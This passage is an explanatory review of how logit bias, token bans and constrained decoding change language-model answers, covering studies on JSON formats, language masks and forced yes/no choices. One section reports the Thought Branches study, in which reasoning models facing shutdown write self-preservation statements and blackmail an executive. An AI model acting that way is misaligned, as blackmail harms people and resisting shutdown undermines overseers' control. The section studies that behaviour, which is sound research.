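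| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.6% | 78.2% |

The mask helped the larger model on three of the four tests and harmed the smaller one on both mathematics tests. Yu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to express the same step, so a ban disrupts it less. Given 16 attempts at each AIME problem, the larger model solved 48.1 per cent of the problems at least once without a ban and 58.8 per cent with the mask.

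The choice of banned words mattered too. On all four tests, the larger model was less accurate when they banned random words than when they banned the reflection words. On BIG-Bench Hard, its accuracy with random words banned was 61.5 per cent, which was also below its score with no ban.

These gains seem to conflict with the large losses that Wang and colleagues found in models trained by imitation. The length limits may explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues stopped each answer at 4,096 tokens, while Wang and colleagues allowed 32,768. Under a tight limit, a ban that shortens the reasoning can raise accuracy because more answers finish before the cutoff. The two studies also used different models and lists, so neither result carries over to reasoning models in general.

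### Deleted sentences that come back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how persistently a model returns to an idea after the idea disappears from the text. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon. Other emails reveal that the executive is having an affair, and some models respond with blackmail. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail.

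They then worked through the reasoning sentence by sentence:

1. They deleted a sentence and had the model continue from that point.
2. They searched the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If it was similar enough, they deleted it too and had the model continue from there.
4. They repeated this until the idea stayed away, and counted the rounds.

They call this count the sentence's resilience. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds. Important planning statements were harder to remove.

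The researchers also compared the models' final decisions with and without each idea, using only the runs in which the idea never came back. Removing self-preservation statements barely changed the decisions (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing plans had a larger effect. Deleting each sentence only once showed little difference between the types, partly because the models often wrote the important sentences again.

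The experiment used a method closer to backtracking, with no logit bias, and checked for a meaning instead of a string of characters. The experiment shows that a model can return to an idea when the context still favours it, as it does after a token ban. It can't show how often this happens with a ban, and most of the results come from one unusual scenario. The researchers also judged similarity with a fairly crude numerical measure. A token ban would probably be easier to get around than their procedure, because the model would only need to change its wording.

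#### Text that doesn't fit

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences they had written or taken from other contexts hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the models had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overrode sentences that did not fit.

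Something similar may apply to positive biases. A moderate bias that selects among already plausible tokens resembles the second kind of insertion. A very large bias that forces an improbable word resembles the first, and the model may continue as if the word were not there. This extends a finding about whole sentences to single tokens, which the experiment did not test.

Reasoning models can also recover from inserted errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), researchers interrupted Phi-4-reasoning-plus with a wrong continuation up to five times, letting it generate one paragraph of its own reasoning between interruptions. The model still solved 96 to 98 per cent of the logic problems, and it often produced expressions of doubt after an insertion. This recovery is an obstacle for a developer who uses a bias to improve an answer, but it also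 limits the damage when a bias forces a bad token.

### Words put in a model's mouth

A bias can make a model write a word that its original scores did not favour. Researchers have studied a more extreme version called prefilling, in which software writes part of the model's reply.

In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. They replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the models whether they had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

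When the researchers then used activation steering to add the internal pattern for "bread" before the forced word, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intentional and made up an explanation for it. Adding the pattern only after the forced word did not have a similar effect. This suggests that the model's answer depended partly on its internal values from before the word appeared, not only on how odd the word looked in the text.

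The finding is relevant to logit bias because the network can use internal values from earlier positions when it processes new tokens, and those values still favour the banned word. At a later step, the model could therefore detect a mismatch with the chosen word, but not whether a bias, a prefill or an unlucky random draw had caused it. If the chosen word were a close synonym, there would be little to detect. The experiment did not involve logit bias, and Anthropic describes the ability as highly unreliable.

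In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues studied how models respond to such an insertion. They chose questions on which a model consistently expressed the same preference, then inserted the opposite answer. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, with no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning that anything was wrong.

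An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model identified the text as foreign, while a conflict with its preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. With a token ban, the model still writes the rest of the text in its own style, so it would probably notice less. But the ban would still conflict with its preference, which could lead it to return to its usual answer.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to logit bias because it changes single words as the model writes, replacing every "the" with another word or phrase, such as "Mandela effect". Some models noticed the anomaly and discussed it in their reasoning. The replacement ignores the model's probabilities, so it is much more conspicuous than the second-best token that a ban usually produces.

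### The white bear

People who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in models, using instructions such as "Do not mention white bear" without biasing the logits.

Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm. They trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal values whether a concept is present. They then compared prompts that mentioned a concept, forbade it or left it out, and excluded answers in which the model disobeyed.

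The forbidden concepts remained easy to detect. At the layer with the largest difference, the average probe score was 0.79 when the prompt forbade the concept and 0.16 when the prompt left it out. Part of this difference is expected, because the instruction names the concept and the averages included the prompt's tokens. But the score was 0.66 even when the prompt only described the concept, for example as a large white mammal living in arctic regions.

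No answer used the forbidden terms, but the answers were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that didn't mention it. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The study did not find a full white bear effect, in which forbidding a concept would make it more prominent than asking for it. In general, the probes detected a concept most strongly when the prompt asked for it, less strongly when the prompt forbade it, and least when the prompt didn't mention it.

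Anthropic's researchers found a similar order in Claude models. They asked the models to copy a sentence and either think or not think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while doing so. The internal pattern for the word was weaker when the models were told not to think about it, but still slightly above its normal level.

These results provide little direct evidence about logit bias. An instruction has to convey the forbidden concept to the model, whereas a logit-bias ban adds nothing to the prompt and so can't make the concept more prominent in this way. The study is more relevant to developers who combine a ban with an instruction. It shows only correlations, so it can't establish that the remaining internal patterns caused the small shift in the text.

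### Where a ban works well

Most words have good alternatives in most places, so banning one usually does little harm to the text. Suppose a model gives three suitable verbs probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Banning the first raises the others to 0.5 and 0.33, and the model could easily have chosen either of them without the ban. Large models seem to handle bans better than small ones, judging by the reports about GPT-4o mini and the results from Yu and colleagues.

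A ban can even improve the text if the model's preferred wording is poor, as with the overused phrases that Paech and colleagues' sampler removed. NoWait shortened reasoning with little loss of accuracy in several large models. In the Taboo study, Gemma's masked descriptions were more compliant than its prompted ones and easier to guess from.

Developers can often predict the result of a ban by running a typical prompt without it and looking at the log-probabilities where the word appears. A participant in xiao.lu's thread pointed out that OpenAI's list would show 19 alternatives to the most likely token. If the next few are synonyms, the ban will probably work as intended. If they are translations or misspellings, the developer can ban those too or suggest a replacement in the prompt. The developer can also use a finite bias, which still lets the word through where no alternative is nearly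 as likely.

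## What does forcing a format, a language or a choice do to the answer?

Output that complies with a constraint can be worse than what the model would have written freely. Requiring a format often lowers accuracy on reasoning tasks, although asking the model for the format usually lowers it more than masking tokens does. Restricting a model to one language can keep it from using words it reasons well with. A fixed list of options can turn a refusal or a qualified answer into a plain yes or no.

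### The dispute over JSON

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the argument about formats. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B, on school word problems and small puzzles such as Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. They compared free text, an instruction to write in a format such as JSON, and JSON mode, a provider setting that restricts output to JSON. Accuracy on these reasoning tasks mostly fell as the restrictions got tighter.

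Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On the Last Letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before writing any reasoning. JSON mode often helped on tasks where the model only picks a label. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash became clearly better at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses.

The company behind Outlines, .txt, replied that the experiment was at fault. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt notes that one of the JSON-mode prompts told the model "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt also objects to the use of a second language model to extract the answers for scoring. On one set of recorded free-text replies, measured accuracy was 35 per cent with a strict search pattern, 57 per cent with the second model and 61 per cent with a more flexible pattern.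 Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, later found an even wider spread, from 54.6 to 90.4 per cent, when three extraction rules were applied to the same Qwen3-8B replies to school word problems.

Kurt then reran Last Letter on Llama-3-8B, using the same prompt with and without a mask. With a JSON prompt, accuracy was 73 per cent without the mask and 77 per cent with it. With a free-text prompt, the figures were 66 and 68 per cent. The test has only 150 questions, so a four-point gain is six questions, and .txt has a commercial interest in the result. But the rerun rules out a large loss from the mask in this case, and the choice of prompt affected accuracy more than the mask did.

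*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) confirmed the result for Llama-3-8B but not for GPT-4o mini. On a puzzle about where objects end up after a series of swaps, GPT-4o mini scored 95.1 per cent in free text and 89.8 per cent with an enforced JSON schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 92.7 per cent in free text and 65.9 per cent with the schema. When it produced JSON through function calling, which Castillo lists separately from constrained decoding, it scored 69.5 per cent in the same test, so most of the larger gap probably did not come from the mask.

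### Room to reason

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) explain in *CRANE* why a very strict grammar can make a problem harder. If a model is asked whether a route connects two points in a network, and the mask allows only "yes" or "no", it has to answer in a single token, after one pass through a fixed number of layers. One such pass can solve only a limited class of problems, known as TC⁰. Unless TC⁰ equals a class called NL, which most computer scientists doubt, no model of fixed depth can solve the route problem this way for networks of every size.

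If the model may write intermediate steps first, each new token gives it another pass through the network. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a suitably built model can then carry out any computation whose number of steps is at most polynomial in the input length. They therefore extend the grammar to accept reasoning followed by an answer, and only the answer has to fit the original rules.

The limit in the proof depends on which outputs a format allows, however the format is enforced, so it also applies to a model that follows a written instruction to answer in one word. The proof covers only finite sets of outputs, so it does not apply to a JSON schema with an open-ended field for reasoning.

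In CRANE, the practical method, the model writes freely until it produces an opening marker such as `<<`. The mask then enforces the grammar up to the closing marker. The table shows accuracy on word problems with letters in place of numbers:

| Model | No reasoning, no mask | No reasoning, mask | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21% | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
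| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

When models wrote no reasoning, adding the mask changed accuracy by between −1 and +5 points across the nine models tested. The masked models did worse than the reasoning ones mainly because they could not write out their reasoning. In a second task, translating sentences into formal logic, the grammar allowed comments, which a model could use to reason. On that task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32 per cent with free reasoning, 39 per cent with the mask and 46 per cent with CRANE.

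### The cost of the request and the cost of the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two costs on ten models. They used mathematics, science and logic questions and four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They first compared free text with a prompt that asked for a format, then turned on the mask without changing the prompt. These are the average changes from free text, in percentage points:

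| Model | Accuracy in free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
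| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the six open-weight models, the researchers estimate that the request lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points and the mask by 1.6. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent but did not make the answers more accurate.

Asking for a format may make answers less accurate by shortening the reasoning. In 71 per cent of paired answers, the formatted version was shorter than the free-form one, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. This is only a correlation, but it fits the theory behind CRANE.

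Three newer commercial models scored no worse on average when asked to use a particular format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did much worse when the software enforced a format other than JSON. With enforced XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output covered only JSON. The older GPT-5-nano did not have this problem with the same prompt and grammar.

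#### Why later studies disagree

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that the mask never lowered average accuracy when the prompt and the required format stayed the same. They tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on mathematics and on Last Letter. They also proved that if the reasoning is already fixed and the mask allows the correct answer, masking can't make that answer less likely, because it only scales up the probabilities of the tokens it allows. The proof does not cover reasoning that the model writes under the mask, because the mask can change that reasoning.

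The scoring rules explain part of the difference between the two studies. Nguyen and colleagues counted any departure from the format as wrong, even valid JSON inside a code block. Gemma-2-9B therefore scored 0 per cent on word problems when only asked for JSON, and 86.7 per cent with the mask. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from badly formatted text. The strict rule suits a program that can't read malformed output, while the lenient rule is better for finding out whether the model reasoned correctly.

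Some of the gain also came from extra information in the mask. On Last Letter, requiring valid JSON after free reasoning left Llama-3-8B at 53.6 per cent, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0 per cent. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya". It gave the right answer when the mask required a fourth letter.

Other results show a larger loss of accuracy from masking. Verma reaches the opposite conclusion to Lee and colleagues in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcing the format cut the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a very large open model, from 92.5 to 35.0 per cent, although the model reached 100 per cent after repair attempts. The same constraint raised a weak model from 0 to 75 per cent.

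Most of the evidence suggests that the mask does the lesser harm, but the exceptions are too large to ignore. A developer can measure the mask's effect by running the same prompt with and without it. Both runs need a generous length limit, because a low one can outweigh every other effect. In one of Verma's tests, the same model scored 0.08 per cent with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18 per cent with a limit of 1,024.

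### Confined to one language

A mask can also keep a model to one language by banning the tokens of another. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that often mixes Chinese and English. On 500 competition mathematics problems in Chinese, 77.4 per cent of its answers switched language at least once. Forcing the model to use only Chinese lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 fewer correct answers.

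Some of the switches to English have an obvious use. The English word "undefined", for instance, is a single token with a precise mathematical meaning, while the two Chinese alternatives take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. The model also switched to English for technical terms and stock phrases such as "Final Answer", and sometimes when it was stuck.

The result reversed on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance examination: the model did better when it used only Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that it reasons better in Chinese on these problems but switches to English anyway. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal values to predict whether a switch would help, and masked tokens only at those points. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the competition problems and 2.9 on the examination questions, with considerable variation between test splits.

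The experiment can't fully separate the value of mixing languages from the harm of banning likely tokens. Such bans can disrupt reasoning on their own, as the bans on reflection words did in some models. The experiment also covers only one model, one pair of languages and one subject, mathematics. Other evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's developers found that rewarding R1 during training for keeping to one language made it somewhat less accurate, while a study of a smaller model on one kind of logic puzzle found that mixing languages did harm.

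*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) cites a separate study of Korean text in which researchers banned the tokens of another script. In that study, text quality varied more with a plain mask than with a method that redistributed the probability with less distortion.

This kind of mask suits only languages with different scripts, such as Chinese and English. If only the final answer has to be in one language, a developer can apply the mask there and leave the reasoning unmasked.

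### How a mask turns "It depends" into "Yes"

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether lying is ever right and allows only " Yes" or " No". Without the mask, the model would almost always begin "It depends":

| First token | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|
| " It" | 0.970 | 0 |
| " Yes" | 0.018 | 0.60 |
| " No" | 0.012 | 0.40 |

The mask removes 97 per cent of the probability and multiplies the remaining 3 per cent by about 33. Random sampling then gives " Yes" 60 per cent of the time, and greedy decoding gives it every time. A second model that started with 60 per cent on " Yes" and 40 per cent on " No" would have the same output distribution under the mask, although only the second model was likely to answer directly without it.

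The pick is also sensitive to wording. If a small change moved 0.6 percentage points from " Yes" to " No", " No" would become the likelier of the two and greedy decoding would output it instead. Even the 1.8 per cent for " Yes" may not stand for agreement, since some of those answers would have continued "Yes, but only if" and the mask cuts off the condition. The mask also removes refusals that begin "I can't".

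The choice of allowed words can also affect accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then restricted the output to alternatives such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". With the same reviews and prompt, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6 to 85.8 per cent.

#### First tokens and full answers

In many multiple-choice tests, the software compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token and records the highest, instead of letting the model write an answer. The recorded letter can differ from the answer the model would have written. If the model would have written "My answer is C", its first token would be "My", and the most likely of the four letters at that position may not be C.

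*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token results with the full answers of models trained to follow instructions. The first-token results often differed from the text, especially on sensitive questions that a model might refuse. They also depended more on the prompt's format and showed more bias towards particular options. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that full answers were more robust when researchers altered the questions. The two methods were equally robust only for Mistral, the one model whose first token matched its text.

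#### When the right choice is none

Adding a way out does not fully solve the problem. Lee gave three small Qwen3 models a list of ten software tools and asked them to name the right one, or "None" if no tool fitted. The mask allowed all eleven answers. Lee compared it with free generation on 200 requests that needed a tool and 200 that did not, in English and Korean. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

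| Model and language | No tool needed | Tool needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The constraint made the models choose tools more accurately, but most became worse at declining to call one. In Lee's example, a router built this way might call a weather service to answer a legal question.

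The constrained answers also had to fit on one line, so Lee ran a third version with the line limit but no mask. For the smallest model in English, the limit accounted for 6.0 of the 29.5 points lost and the mask for 23.5. In Korean, the limit lowered the score by 20.0 points and the mask raised it by 19.5, so a comparison without the third version would have shown almost no effect. In 545 of the 698 cases where the mask turned a wrong answer into a correct "None", the earlier output had no readable answer. The mask repaired the format in those cases, which is not evidence of better judgement.

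### Reading opinions from forced answers

Researchers often use multiple-choice surveys to measure the political views of language models. A popular one is the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements place the respondent on an economic and a social scale. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that used the test and found that most forced the model to pick one of the test's options.

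In the researchers' own experiments, models gave substantively different answers when they did not have to pick an option. The answers also changed with how the researchers forced the choice and with paraphrases of the statements. They differed again when the models could respond at length, as they would to an ordinary user.

Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent and practical basis for large comparisons, and cites earlier work in which models leaned in the same direction on a range of questionnaires. The paper acknowledges that fixed choices miss much of what a model would express in open answers, and limits its conclusions to positions on this test. This is reasonable, because if the questionnaires all force a choice, they could share the same distortion, which makes their agreement weak support for anything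 broader.

A forced answer shows which of the offered options the model ranks highest under one prompt. To call that the model's opinion, a researcher needs evidence that the model also gives the same answer freely and when the question is reworded. Forced answers can also mislead comparisons between models, since one may refuse or qualify far more often than another, and masking the other tokens hides this difference. The problem is smaller for factual questions with one correct option, where a refusal or "It depends" would count as wrong anyway.

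### Reason first, constrain last

The best-supported remedy for lost accuracy is to let the model reason freely and apply the mask only to the final answer. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested this by having models answer in free text, then convert the answer to the required format in a second pass. This improved accuracy significantly over a single formatted pass in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in two. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11.

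The two-pass method also helped with writing. When Qwen3-32B had to write directly in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, its quality score fell by 6.8 points, or by 7.8 when the researchers removed the markup before grading. With two passes, the losses were 0.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. Using the model's built-in reasoning did not eliminate the difference.

Two passes use roughly twice as many tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a single pass in which the model reasons in free text and then switches to masked JSON, which added fewer than 15 tokens. On Last Letter, Qwen3-1.7B scored 65.2 per cent with this method, compared with 9.8 per cent when it had to reason inside a JSON field. Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher with the JSON field, at 79.6 per cent compared with 76.4 per cent.

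Switching between free and constrained text during generation weakens the guarantee. For example, if the model never writes CRANE's opening marker, the mask never starts. In Banerjee and colleagues' word problems, 88 to 100 per cent of CRANE's expressions were valid, depending on the model. Reasoning first also doesn't help if the list lacks the right option, so a model can conclude "It depends" and still have to write "Yes" or "No".

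### An option to decline

A list of allowed answers can include "Other", "None" or "It depends", but the option helps only if the model is likely to use that wording. In the example about lying, the model puts 97 per cent of its probability on " It", so allowing "It depends" would preserve that probability. Allowing "Other" would probably change little, because the mask does not transfer the probability of " It" to a different word with a similar role. The prompt should therefore list the extra option and explain when to use it. Lee's prompts did this, but the small models still declined less often under the mask, so a developer also has to test how often the model uses the option.

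### Recording what the mask removed

The software can also record how much probability the mask removes at each step. This is 0.97 in the example about lying and zero for the second model, which already put all its probability on yes or no. Recording it distinguishes two cases that look identical in the output, and takes almost no extra computation if the program has the original probabilities. If a hosted model returns only the most likely tokens, a developer can run the prompt without the mask and add up the probabilities of the allowed answers, including variants with different capitals and spaces.

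Lee measured this quantity for the first token of each answer. It strongly predicted how much the mask harmed the answer, but only above about 0.48. That threshold has an uncertainty range of 0.32 to 0.52 and comes from an exploratory analysis of small models, so other systems will need their own.

A high value can be a false alarm. If the model was about to write "The answer is yes", the mask removes " The" and nearly all the probability, but "Yes" still summarises the answer correctly. A low value at the first token doesn't rule out a problem later. In the PyTorch example, the mask removed 99.59 per cent of the probability only after the model had written `matrix_`, so for longer outputs the developer should record the value at every step. When the value is high, the developer can read a few replies generated without the mask to see whether the model was refusing, qualifying its answer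 or just starting with a different word.
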